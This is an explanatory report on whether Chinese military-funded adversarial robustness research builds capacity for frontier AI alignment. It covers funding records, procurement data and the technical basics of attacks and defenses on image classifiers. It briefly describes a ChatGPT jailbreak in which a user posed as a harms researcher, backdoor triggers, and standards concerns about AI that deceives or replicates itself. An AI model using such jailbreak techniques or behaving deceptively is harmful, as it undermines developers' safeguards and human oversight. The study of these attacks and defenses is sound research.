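# Does Chinese Defense-Funded Robustness Research Build Capacity for Frontier AI Alignment?

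## The question and its terms

Chinese military and defense-industry bodies fund some of the country's research on how to attack AI systems and how to defend them. This research concerns adversarial robustness, which is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses inputs to make it fail. Researchers in a neighboring field, AI alignment, try to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, including when nobody is checking. They worry most about frontier models, the general-purpose models at or near the highest current level of capability, because a failure in one of these could be catastrophic.

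Chinese defense funding for robustness research may build up researchers, methods and laboratories that can later help align frontier models. Or it may keep talented people working on a narrow set of problems, chiefly attacks and machine perception, that matter to a military but don't address the hard part of alignment. Much of the disagreement depends on what words like "robustness" and "safety" cover, in English and especially in Chinese.

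### Classifiers, language models and how they fail

A neural network is a program whose behavior depends mostly on a very large set of numbers, its weights, rather than on rules a programmer wrote. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the weights using examples until the network recognizes patterns and can perform its tasks (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026, glossary of the *International AI Safety Report*).

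A classifier is a network with a fixed list of possible answers. Given a photograph, it turns the pixel values into a score for each label (truck, bus, tank) and returns the label with the highest score. Machine perception, which means recognizing objects in images, radar returns or sound, relies heavily on classifiers. A language model's output is open-ended. It takes in text and computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next. Software then picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. Chatbots are language models that developers have trained further, partly on human ratings of answers.

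An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, often slightly, to make a model get it wrong. When the model is an image classifier, the mistake is easy to see. For example, a faint change to the pixels can make it label a truck as a bus. Attacks on language models often use plain words. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (2023) describes one early attack on ChatGPT, in which the user posed as a researcher on the harms of language models and asked for test cases of what a model should not say. The most direct defense is adversarial training, in which developers train a model on the worst inputs they can find for it. Robustness researchers also study backdoors, which are hidden behaviors that someone has planted in a model and that appear only when a trigger is present, such as a certain patch in the corner of an image.

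Alignment is separate from robustness, because a model can withstand every known attack while pursuing the wrong goal, or have the right goal and still be fooled by a well-designed attack. Alignment researchers worry most about cases that may involve no attacker, in which the system itself hides what it is doing or resists correction. The outcome they fear is loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop the system.

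### Safety, security and anquan

English distinguishes "safety" from "security", but AI researchers disagree about where the boundary lies. *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (Lin, Sun and Shroff, 2025) bases the distinction on intent, defining AI safety as concerned with unintended harm and AI security with deliberate attacks. It gives the example of a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, will reveal accidental corruption. But an eavesdropper who alters the message can also recompute the checksum, so stopping the eavesdropper takes cryptography with a secret key.

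Many researchers use "safety" more widely. The *International AI Safety Report* covers malicious use as well as malfunctions, while Bengio and colleagues reserve "security" for resilience to technical interference such as cyberattacks or leaks of source code. The wider usage suits this question better, since catastrophe could come from an attacker or from the system itself. In that sense, AI safety means preventing harm from AI systems, whether or not anyone hostile is involved, and AI security means protecting AI systems from hostile people.

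Research on adversarial robustness, such as work on fooling image classifiers, counts as security research under one scheme and safety research under another. Lin and colleagues put attacks that cause misclassification under security and only robustness to natural changes in the data under safety. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (2022), from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University, treats robustness as one of three areas of AI safety research, along with interpretability and reward learning.

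Chinese uses one word, *anquan* (安全), for both "safety" and "security". In March 2026 the Ministry of State Security, whose Chinese name includes the word, issued guidance on the AI agent OpenClaw, which is nicknamed "lobster". The newsletter AI Safety in China translates the guidance's title as the "Safe Lobster Farming Manual", so the same word is translated as "security" in the ministry's name and "safe" in the manual's title.

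Whether a translator writes "security" or "safety" can change what a whole program appears to be about. In February 2024 TC260, China's standards committee for cybersecurity, released a document for companies that offer chatbots and image generators. The committee's own English title begins "Basic security requirements". CSET's translators called it *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), explaining that the text mainly concerns accidents and unforeseen problems, and much less deliberate abuse or sabotage. "Security" suggests rules against hackers and model theft, while "safety" suggests tests for dangerous behavior, but most of the text doesn't fit either description well. TC260 requires companies to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the material is "illegal and unhealthy information", and to screen for 31 listed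 risks. It also asks them, in one sentence, to watch for AI that could deceive humans, replicate itself or modify itself.

That sentence is the part an alignment researcher would care about. But *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a late-2024 survey of Chinese bodies that resemble the British and American AI safety institutes, reports that the first draft of the national standard that grew out of the document left out the long-term risks. China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) describes standards that China's internet regulator released in March 2025. They again list 31 risks, with violations of "core socialist values" at the top.

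Translation can also make safety research look like security research. A 2021 paper by Liu, Zhang and colleagues discusses AI with general, human-like abilities that people might fail to control. It proposes countermeasures that include choosing such a system's motivations and giving it human values, and it cites Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a founding text of the alignment field. But its English title is *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence*, which sounds like network defense, and a search for "safety" in English titles would miss it. The Chinese title uses *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". Jeffrey Ding, who translates Chinese writing on AI, avoids the problem by printing both words, as in ChinAI's *AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report (CAICT 2025)*.

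Official usage has also changed. In Communist Party documents, "safe/secure, reliable and controllable" AI historically referred mainly to national security and sovereign control over the technology, according to the China analyst Matt Sheehan, quoted in *Chinese AISI Counterparts*. By September 2025, TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 covered nearly thirty risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) note that these include politically sensitive content, help with building nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of human control. They add that controlling political content has driven China's binding AI rules so far and will probably still take priority. TC260 had released version 3.0 by September 2026, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*.

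A Chinese grant for "AI *anquan*" could pay for censorship filters, protection against hackers, tests of image classifiers or work on loss of control. Only the research itself, not the grant's title, can show which.

### What one survey counts

Any claim about how much Chinese safety research exists depends on how safety research is defined. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks research trends, notes in *How we define AI safety tools* that the field has no widely accepted standard for what to include, so the Observatory had to write its own.

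Concordia AI, an organization that works on AI safety with a focus on China, explains what it counts as AI safety in *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024). It excludes AI security, which it defines as protecting model weights, data and computing facilities. It also excludes lethal autonomous weapons, to focus on non-military risks. But it includes the robustness of frontier systems to adversarial attack, because it considers some security topics to be safety topics too. It distinguishes robustness ("resilience to external perturbation") from alignment, which it defines as controlling what AI systems tend to do and making their actions beneficial to society.

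Concordia AI counts only papers on frontier models, mainly large models and AI for scientific research, and acknowledges that this rule excludes many safety-relevant papers on smaller models. The rule excludes a paper on fooling an ordinary image classifier but includes one by researchers at Tsinghua University and the company RealAI, who attacked the chatbots Bard and GPT-4V with altered images. A robustness group can therefore enter the statistics by applying a familiar kind of attack to a larger model, without taking up any new question about the model's goals. Whether doing so already contributes to alignment is one of the central questions in the dispute.

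### People, methods and institutions

Capacity means the people, methods and institutions able to do a kind of work. CAICT, a think tank under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, recommended building all three in an early policy document, its *AI Security White Paper*, which DigiChina translated in 2019. The white paper recommends more research on attack and defense, platforms for practicing them, a larger "talent corps" and outside bodies to test AI products. Its idea of security also covered unemployment and, in one line, better agreement between AI and human values. Because the ministry is civilian, the white paper is evidence of what Chinese planners wanted, not of what the military funded.

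Capacity includes methods, people and institutions, and research can build one without building the others. Alignment researchers anywhere can use a published method, whoever funded it. People can take their skills to a new subject only if someone funds the new work and their old employer releases them. Institutions change subject even more slowly, because a laboratory has a mandate and a reputation. Peng Cheng Lab, a state-backed laboratory in Shenzhen that supplies computing power for research, is a mixed case. Its researchers have worked on safety-related problems and its director, Gao Wen, has warned of severe AI accidents, but *Chinese AISI Counterparts* rates it a less suitable partner for foreign safety institutes because of its close links to the Chinese military.

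Research is defense-funded if a military or defense-industry body paid for all or part of it and a grant line or official document shows this. Other links to such a body are weaker evidence than a grant.

### Two arguments about the money

"Carry-over" is the use in alignment work of capacity that robustness or security work built. The hopeful argument runs as follows.

1. Defense money trains people in how AI models fail, and in how to measure and repair the failures.
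2. Those skills apply to the alignment of frontier models.
3. The people, and the laboratories that employ them, are free to move into alignment work.
4. The money therefore adds to the capacity for alignment.

The argument is a reconstruction. Published work supports parts of it, but none of the works discussed here applies it to Chinese defense money. The link between the skills and alignment has the best support. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* connected the two lines of research under the name "adversarial alignment", the testing of aligned models on hostile inputs. The paper says this matters to alignment researchers because, if an advanced model could threaten humanity, an attack that made it act harmfully even once would be devastating. *The Alignment Problem in Context* (2023) goes further and treats the harmful outputs that attackers can elicit from language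 models as alignment failures in themselves.

Concordia AI makes a similar assumption about people, that those who did strong research before will also do strong safety research. It uses a group's best-paper awards and citation rankings to predict the quality of its future safety work, and does not consider who funded the earlier research.

The opposing argument is about lock-in: a research agenda persists because leaving it is costly, even when another would be more valuable.

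1. Funders choose the problems that researchers work on.
2. Careers, data sets and equipment form around those problems, so that leaving them becomes expensive.
3. The central problems of alignment lie elsewhere.
4. The money therefore holds talented people away from alignment.

This is also a reconstruction, and the closest published work concerns the United States. *Basic Research, Lethal Effects* (2024) studies the Pentagon's calls for research proposals and describes a process of "mutual enlistment", in which the calls draw academics toward military priorities and what the laboratories promise shapes those priorities in turn. In that account, funders strongly influence which problems are chosen but do not choose them alone.

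Lin and colleagues' intent-based definitions partly support the claim that alignment's central problems lie elsewhere. They place misaligned objectives under safety and hostile attacks under security, with different methods for each. But Lin and colleagues also describe the two as deeply intertwined, and they do not argue that security funding deprives alignment of resources.

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, offer support for both sides. They argue that badly chosen objectives hindered robustness research for a decade and that later tests showed most of the proposed defenses were flawed. They also see language models as a fresh start that can build on this experience. They criticize the field's research habits, which could have misdirected it under any funder.

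The two arguments conflict over whether the skills of robustness research apply to the central problems of alignment or mostly do not, and over whether researchers can easily leave a defense-funded agenda. Both can be right about the rest. Defense money could increase the number of people who understand how models fail and also, for some years at least, keep most of them working on radar images.

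Both conclusions also depend on the counterfactual, or what would have happened without the defense money. The money added little capacity if civilian agencies would have trained the same people anyway, and it took little away from alignment if those people would otherwise have gone into advertising or face recognition.

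## Which Chinese research counts as defense-funded

Chinese universities publish lists of their staff's research projects, and some of these lists name military funders. China University of Mining and Technology, for example, lists a one-year applied research project that began in December 2025 and is funded by the Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission, which commands China's armed forces. The university files the project under "GF", short for *guofang* (national defense), and prints asterisks in place of its title.

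The Science and Technology Commission also funds "equipment pre-research", which precedes development of a particular weapon or system. Central South University records one such project at its aerospace institute, with a code instead of a title. The record lists the amount as 300.0, without a unit. If the unit is ten thousand yuan, which is common in Chinese budgets, the project received 3 million yuan, or a little over $400,000. The Commission's basic research program is often called "173". Neither university's record uses that name, so a "173" project on a researcher's CV is weaker evidence than a record that names the Commission.

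The regulator of the defense industry gives its own grants. The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND) is a civilian agency, but it funds research to meet the needs of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), so its grants count as defense money. SASTIND's *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry* (2018), a call for proposals that CSET published in English, offered three kinds of grant under the National Defense Basic Scientific Research Plan:

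- 3 to 5 million yuan for work leading to prototypes, software and technical standards
- 1 to 3 million yuan for basic theories and methods
- 500,000 to 1 million yuan for universities that SASTIND supports jointly with the Ministry of Education, to strengthen defense-related subjects and train "reserves of talent"

Projects were to run for two to three years. A civilian organization could lead a project only if it had a partner that might use the results in the defense industry.

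SASTIND named 17 main tasks and 24 exploratory areas. They included recognizing and tracking targets in complex scenes, making decisions on virtual battlefields, and finding flaws in firmware, the software built into devices. None concerned attacks on AI models. But universities with the smallest grants could choose their own topics within approved subjects, so SASTIND may have funded robustness research not listed in the call. The agency has continued to fund civilian universities since then. For example, China University of Mining and Technology lists a basic research project in its school of mechanics and civil engineering that SASTIND supported in 2023 and 2024.

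Military bodies also hire universities directly. Central South University records a technology development contract from the aerospace college of the National University of Defense Technology, a military university. Chinese universities file such client-commissioned work as *hengxiang* ("horizontal") and projects from state programs, including the equipment pre-research project, as *zongxiang* ("vertical"). A contract counts as defense funding for research if the client paid for research rather than a finished product.

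### Reading an acknowledgment

A defense grant can be easy to miss in the list of funders at the end of a paper. *Analysis of the Dick Effect for AI-based Dynamic Gravimeter* (2025) is a physics paper about an instrument that measures gravity (the "AI" stands for atom interferometer). Its funders include the National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC), which is the main civilian funder of basic research, the crewed space program, and Hubei province. It also lists a grant labeled "Defense Industrial Technology Development", numbered JCKY2022130C012. The letters JCKY match *jichu keyan*, the "basic scientific research" in the Chinese name of SASTIND's plan. SASTIND's 2018 call doesn't use the prefix, so the link is an inference, but the word "defense" in the label is enough to classify the grant.

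Robustness papers are harder to classify. *Adversarial YOLO* (2021) presents a defense that trains an object detector to spot patterns people can wear or carry to hide from it. The paper lists two funders, a civilian Beijing talent program and the Innovation Foundation of the Qian Xuesen Laboratory of Space Technology. The laboratory's money would count as defense funding if an official document placed the laboratory inside a defense conglomerate, but the acknowledgment names no parent body, and space research can be civilian or military. The acknowledgment alone therefore shows only that the paper may be defense-funded.

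*Salient Feature Extractor for Adversarial Defense on Deep Neural Networks* (2021) shows a different problem, which is that police funding can be mistaken for military funding. Its method separates the image features that matter for the label from those that don't, and uses the difference to detect altered images. Most of the paper's funders are civilian, but one grant came from a key laboratory of the Ministry of Public Security, which runs the police. That grant is security money in the everyday sense, but it isn't defense funding, because the police are neither a military nor a defense-industry body.

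Many robustness papers show no sign of defense money. *Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (2020), which trains models against a range of attacks on each image, lists support from national research grants, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, two Tsinghua University programs (one joint with Huawei) and the chipmaker NVIDIA. One author also had fellowships from Microsoft Research Asia and Baidu.

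Even an NSFC grant may contain defense money. The foundation runs the NSAF Joint Fund with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, which develops the country's nuclear weapons. *Twenty Years of the NSAF Joint Fund*, by Wang of the weapons academy, Li of the foundation and colleagues, describes the fund as a model for "requirement-led" basic research. A grant from this fund meets the definition of defense funding, although a reader who saw only the foundation's name would take it for civilian money.

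Acknowledgments rarely show how large each grant was or what it paid for. A defense grant in a list of eight might have paid for most of the experiments or for one student's computer, and the paper would count as defense-funded either way. This method is reasonable for finding out where defense money goes, but not for estimating how much of the research depends on it.

### What the military buys

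Much more detailed figures exist for what the PLA buys than for what it funds. In the CSET study *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) examined 2,857 public notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded. "Military-civil fusion" is Beijing's policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into military modernization. The notices date from January 2023 to December 2024, with some missing from the first four months. The researchers found them using keyword searches and language models, used language models again to extract the winners, bidders and prices, and checked a subset by hand.

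At least one contract went to each of 1,560 organizations. McFaul and colleagues used company registers and the organizations' own websites to sort the 338 that won two or more into state-owned enterprises, research institutions and "nontraditional vendors", which are companies that don't report being state-owned. The 243 nontraditional vendors won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, and research institutions won 423. Where the price was known, nontraditional vendors' contracts averaged about $170,000, compared with about $747,000 for state-owned enterprises and $161,000 for research institutions.

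The old defense sector still won many contracts. The Chinese Academy of Sciences, a large state network of research institutes, won 92, and the electronics conglomerate CETC won 90. The "Seven Sons of National Defense", a group of universities with close ties to the military and the defense industry, together won 114. Civilian universities also won contracts, including 15 for Shanghai Jiao Tong University and seven for Tsinghua.

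These figures do not measure research funding. McFaul and colleagues included any contract that supported the development or use of AI-enabled or autonomous technology, so their data cover drones, virtual reality platforms, logistics systems and factory robots. They conclude that even the contracts that went to civilian universities were for products with clear military applications rather than basic research. Grants pay for work whose outcome is uncertain, and academics can often publish the results, whereas a buyer usually wants a working product and may have no interest in a paper.

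A few of the contracts come close to robustness research. Tsinghua won one for software that generates "AI adversarial virtual targets" for drones. Beijing Jiaotong University won another for a module and test environment to analyze uncertainty in deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. McFaul and colleagues think this will probably help to assess how robust certain systems are. Such contracts show that the PLA wants these skills and that civilian universities have them, but not that the PLA paid to create them. The skills may have come from years of civilian grants, in which case the military was using existing capacity rather than building it.

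The sums in the study are also small compared with China's military budget. The 2,090 notices that included a price totaled $535.5 million over two years, while estimates of Chinese military spending are several hundred billion dollars a year.

### Hard cases

*Modeling Adversarial Noise for Adversarial Training* (2021) doesn't count as defense-funded because none of its grants is from a named defense body. It lists NSFC grants, money from Xidian University's innovation fund, three Australian Research Council projects and a Hong Kong grant. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank that tracks the defense links of Chinese universities, rates Xidian "very high" risk. But classifying papers by university would mean labeling this work as Chinese defense research even though Australian taxpayers helped fund it.

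The risk ratings don't identify military contractors reliably either. McFaul and colleagues found 51 universities with at least two AI-related PLA contracts. The institute rated 29 of them "high" or "very high" risk and 14 "medium" or "low", and hadn't rated the other eight. East China Normal University, which it rated "low", won five contracts.

Civilian agencies evidently pay for research with obvious military uses, so counting defense-funded papers by topic would give too high a number. *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition* (2022) describes an attack on classifiers of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) images, which are made from radar echoes. The attack adds simulated reflectors to images of tanks, armored vehicles and other targets, and in one test it fooled eight neural networks 79 percent of the time on average. The images came from a US Air Force data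 set, yet the paper lists only a national research program, the NSFC and a talent program in the city of Changsha as funders. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (2024), on attacks against the same kind of system, lists some of the same grants and no defense body.

A paper from a military university counts as defense-funded even without a grant line if its authors work for the PLA, because the military pays their salaries. An official document showing that the military runs the university is enough evidence. A database kept by the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute (CASI) can help. It separates military academies, such as the Dalian Naval Academy, from police universities, and lists the parent bodies of some defense laboratories. These papers still belong in a separate column from grants, because a military salary doesn't show whether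 anyone in the armed forces chose the topic, and the argument about lock-in depends on who chose it.

Beihang University in Beijing is a less clear case. It is one of the Seven Sons, but it answers to the civilian Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, not the PLA. *A Survey of Neural Network Robustness Assessment in Image Recognition* (2024), from a key laboratory at Beihang, includes no funding acknowledgment. Defense money may have paid for the survey, but nothing in it shows this, so the right classification is "unknown" rather than civilian or military.

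Shandong University's *GFJG-典型目标特定数据集建设KM20240038* (2024) records a project to build a data set of "typical targets". The university labels it "military industry" but doesn't name the funder. It is one of several projects listed for the professor in charge, who works on computer vision. The neighboring entries are a study of how to find the most noticeable objects in images with depth information and an award for young scientists. The label is good evidence that defense money paid for the data set. It doesn't make the professor's other papers defense-funded, though equipment or students from one project may have helped with another. The test for each paper is whether its own acknowledgment names the defense project.

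iFlytek Digital, which makes speech and data software, sells to the Chinese military. It won 20 of the contracts in the procurement study, more than any other nontraditional vendor. These included contracts for a speech processing and translation system and a decision-support system. The company was a subsidiary of the AI company iFlytek until 2021, and iFlytek executives were still among its ultimate owners after the sale. Income from the PLA may well support the company's research, but so does income from every other customer, and a sales contract doesn't show which research the money paid for. A paper by the company's staff would therefore need separate evidence of defense funding.

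### What the records leave out

Classified projects are the most obvious gap. McFaul and colleagues worked only from public notices and write that their figures almost certainly understate what the defense sector buys. The same must be true of grants, since SASTIND's call required applicants to follow secrecy rules. The gap may matter less for a count of published papers, because classified work often produces none, but it makes any total of defense money or trained people too low by an unknown amount.

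Unlabeled grants also make the count too low. One defense project at China University of Mining and Technology, from April 2025, names its funder only as *moubu* (某部), "a certain ministry" or "a certain unit". A search for the names of military bodies would miss a paper that used the same wording in its acknowledgment. It would also miss the NSAF fund and papers without an acknowledgment.

Other methods of counting make the total too high. Counting everything from the Seven Sons, or from universities with a high risk rating, includes much civilian work. Treating a paper with one defense grant and seven civilian ones as wholly military exaggerates the military's share of its funding. Using procurement contracts to measure research funding adds drones and training simulators to the total and leaves out research grants.

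These sources also don't show how common defense funding is in robustness research. Six of the seven robustness papers above have an acknowledgment, and none of those acknowledgments lists the Central Military Commission or SASTIND. The papers aren't a random sample, so this doesn't show that such grants are rare. But the existence of military research programs isn't enough to support a claim that the Chinese military pays for much of the field.

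There appears to be no public estimate of the defense share of all Chinese robustness funding. An estimate would require the amounts of the defense grants, most of which are missing, and a total for the whole field, including what companies such as Huawei and Baidu spend on their own research. Acknowledgments seldom reveal that company spending. Omitting it would overstate the defense share, while omitting hidden defense grants would understate it, and public records don't show which error is larger. A careful count of papers that name a defense funder would still give a minimum for the number of defense-funded papers.

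## What adversarial robustness research studies and produces

Robustness researchers produce attacks, which show that a model fails on certain altered inputs, and defenses, which prevent or detect such failures. An attack is much easier to verify than a defense, because one altered image that fools a classifier proves it vulnerable, while verifying a defense requires ruling out failure on every image an attacker might try. This is one reason new attacks have often defeated defenses that looked sound.

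### Why small changes fool a model

The simplest case is a linear classifier. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results, and chooses one label if the total score is positive and the other if it is negative. Suppose an attacker may change each input by at most ε. The most damaging choice is to make every change push the score in the same direction, and the shift is then

$$\varepsilon\,(|w_1| + |w_2| + \dots + |w_n|) = \varepsilon\, m\, n$$

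where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the weights, $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ is the average absolute weight. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used this argument to explain why changes too small for people to notice can alter a model's answer.

A color image of 32 by 32 pixels has about 3,000 inputs, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value. If the average absolute weight is 0.01 and ε is 8/255, about 3 percent of the range from darkest to brightest, the score can shift by 8/255 × 0.01 × 3,000, or about 0.94. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, a score of 0.94 means 72 percent confidence, so the attacker can reverse any decision made with less confidence than that.

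Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because most of the changes cancel out. If every weight had a size of 0.01 and each input moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the typical shift would be about 0.017. An attacker can cause a larger shift in a larger image because it has more inputs to change. A 224-by-224-pixel image has about 150,000 inputs, so with the same average weight size, the largest shift would be about 47.

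Goodfellow and colleagues tested the argument on a linear classifier that distinguished handwritten 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6 percent on ordinary images and 99 percent when each pixel could change by a quarter of its range.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks, though not linear, behave almost linearly close to any given input. Attacks based on this assumption work well, which made the explanation popular. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports a direct test that counts against it. Many networks consist of a large number of linear pieces joined together, and if the explanation were right, an image and its altered version would lie on the same piece. They usually lay on different pieces, and the network was less linear in the direction of the attack than in random directions. The linear case still shows how many tiny changes can add up,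 but it doesn't fully explain what happens in a neural network.

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) offer a geometric explanation of adversarial examples in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*. They studied the set of all images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90 percent confidence. For an ordinary network and 32-by-32 images, this set had an effective dimension of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class had an effective dimension of about 10. The network's "cat" set therefore fills so much of the space of possible images that almost any image is close to one in the set.

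Salvatore and colleagues compared 18 networks and found that the more robust ones had lower-dimensional sets, although even the best networks' sets had about 250 dimensions. This is a correlation, supported by a simplified mathematical model, so it doesn't prove that reducing the sets' dimension would make a network robust. More than a decade after the discovery of adversarial examples, researchers still disagree about their cause.

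### Attacks that carry over to unknown models

An attacker who has a model's weights can compute which changes to an image do the most damage. Most attackers don't have the weights, but they can prepare altered images on a model of their own and hope the images also fool the target, an effect researchers call transfer. The attacks available in 2017 that refined an image over many steps nearly always fooled the model they had been prepared on, but they transferred poorly because they exploited quirks of that model.

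*Boosting Adversarial Attacks with Momentum* (Dong, Liao et al., 2017), by a team mostly at Tsinghua University, greatly reduced the trade-off. It uses momentum, a technique from ordinary training in which each step keeps some of the direction of earlier steps. This steadies the search and makes it less likely to settle on a change that works against only one model.

They tested the method on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, and allowed each pixel value to change by at most 16 out of 255. Images prepared on a network called Inception v3 fooled that network every time, with or without momentum. Momentum raised their success rate against a different network, Inception v4, from 23 to 49 percent. When they prepared images on three networks and tried them on Inception v3, which was not one of the three, momentum raised the success rate from 72 to 88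 percent.

The same approach worked less well against held-out networks that were adversarially trained. It fooled them 23 to 40 percent of the time, roughly twice the rate without momentum. Dong and colleagues believed these were the most robust ImageNet models then available, so the result was also a warning to people who relied on them. Dong and colleagues name no defense body in their acknowledgment.

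The momentum method won both attack tracks of a 2017 competition at NIPS, a leading machine learning conference, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) confirms. It is still a common baseline. *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix* (2025) adds a new technique to the momentum method and seven related attacks, and reports higher success rates. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026) reviews the wider field and cites many later variants. Much of this newer work looks incremental because it raises success rates on the same kind of image classifier.

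### Attacks in the physical world

The Tsinghua attack altered image files. Attacking a model by changing only the object in front of the camera is harder, because the pattern on the object must keep working as the distance, angle and light vary. Wang, Liu and colleagues at Beihang University studied this problem in *Dual Attention Suppression Attack* (2021). They wanted a pattern for a car that would mislead many models. They had noticed that different networks rely on similar parts of an image, so they designed the pattern to draw the networks' attention away from the car. They based it on an ordinary picture, such as a smiley-face sticker, so that it would look unremarkable to people.

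For the physical test, they printed the pattern, stuck it on a toy car and took 144 photographs with a phone, covering eight directions, three angles, two distances and three surroundings. They then ran four object detectors, which are programs that draw a box around each object and label it. They scored each detector by its share of correct detections, counting a box only if it overlapped the object's true position well enough. The score fell from 94 to 55 percent for Mask R-CNN, from 90 to 56 percent for SSD, from 68 to 44 percent for Faster R-CNN, and only from 100 to 92 percent for YOLO-v5.

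In a survey of 106 people, about 60 percent thought the pattern looked natural, compared with 43 percent for the best earlier method. Wang and colleagues left tests on a real vehicle for future work. The experiment shows that such patterns can survive printing and photography at small scale, but their effect depends heavily on the detector.

Research on physical attacks was still active in 2026, when two papers cited the Beihang study. *R-PGA* concerns camouflage meant to keep working as the lighting changes, and *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* concerns printed patterns viewed from almost directly overhead.

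### Adversarial training

Adversarial training is the standard defense, and Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, expressed its aim as a single formula. For an attacker who may change each input number by at most ε, as in the linear example, the formula is

$$\min_{w}\; \mathrm{Average}\Big[\max_{|d_i|\,\le\,\varepsilon}\; \mathrm{Loss}(w;\; x+d;\; y)\Big]$$

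Here $x$ is an input, such as an image, and $y$ is its correct label. The average is over all the examples the model might receive. The attacker changes the input by $d$, and $d_i$ is the change to one number in the input, such as a pixel value. The model's parameters, or weights, are $w$. The loss measures how wrong the model is on the altered input.

The inner $\max$ is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed change that increases the loss most. The outer $\min$ is the developer's problem of choosing weights that keep this worst-case loss small on average. In practice, software searches for a damaging change to each training image, adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered image, and repeats this many times. The search may miss the worst change, so good results in training don't guarantee that the model is robust.

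Researchers measure success by robust accuracy, the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack. In 2017 Mądry and colleagues reached 89 percent on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and 46 percent on CIFAR-10, which contains 32-by-32-pixel photographs in ten categories. The best CIFAR-10 model listed in *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) reaches 75 percent, so it still misclassifies about a quarter of the images under attack. The two CIFAR-10 figures come from different attacks and are only roughly comparable.

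Larger models and more training data improve robustness. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) describes earlier work in which robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off near 90 percent, partly because some of the altered images also fool people. No model in Bunzel's list comes close to that limit, so it appears to be a projection.

Robustness also reduces accuracy on unaltered images. Bunzel compared 186 robust models, published between 2018 and 2024, with models that had no adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8/255, the robust models were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate on unaltered images than ordinary models of the same or a similar design. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the gap was 17.5 points. A developer who expects few attacks may reasonably decide that robustness isn't worth this loss of accuracy.

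Chinese researchers have worked on defenses as well as attacks, and adversarial distributional training is one variant of this method.

### Testing against an informed attacker

A defense can pass a weak test without making a model much safer, because it may only make damaging inputs harder for one search method to find. Researchers therefore expect testers to use their knowledge of how a defense works to design an attack against it. Mądry and colleagues partly met this expectation by publishing their code and inviting others to break their models.

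The rule came from experience. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) notes that stronger attacks had already broken many proposed defenses. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, made the problem easier to measure. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models and found that earlier tests had often overstated robust accuracy by more than 10 percentage points.

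A standard set of attacks is only a minimum test, because it isn't designed for any particular defense. It also covers only some kinds of change to the input. *Auto-ART* describes another benchmark that tried nine types of attack at 20 strengths on 16 models. Robust accuracy was worse than random guessing when only the worst result across all the attacks counted. Evidently, a developer can infer little from protection against one kind of change about protection against the others.

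Even a good test gives only an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack may appear later. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a pattern in which researchers show that a defense without guarantees works against known attacks, and a stronger or better-tuned attack later weakens it.

### Certified defenses

A certified defense includes a mathematical proof that no change below a stated size will alter the model's answer for a given input. It therefore covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. These proofs give a lower limit on robust accuracy. *LiST* (2026) explains that the true value lies between this limit and the model's accuracy under the best attack.

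One approach is to check the network exhaustively. For common types of network this problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves it quickly in every case, and exhaustive checking becomes impractical for large networks.

Randomized smoothing avoids this difficulty. Software adds random noise to many copies of an image, asks the classifier to label each copy and returns the most common label. A small deliberate change can't affect the vote much, because the noise is far larger. Cohen and colleagues proved that the answer stays the same for every change smaller than

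$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $p_A$ is the probability of the winning label and $p_B$ is that of the runner-up. The function $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve. With $\sigma$ = 0.5, $p_A$ = 0.9 and $p_B$ = 0.1, the radius $R$ is about 0.64.

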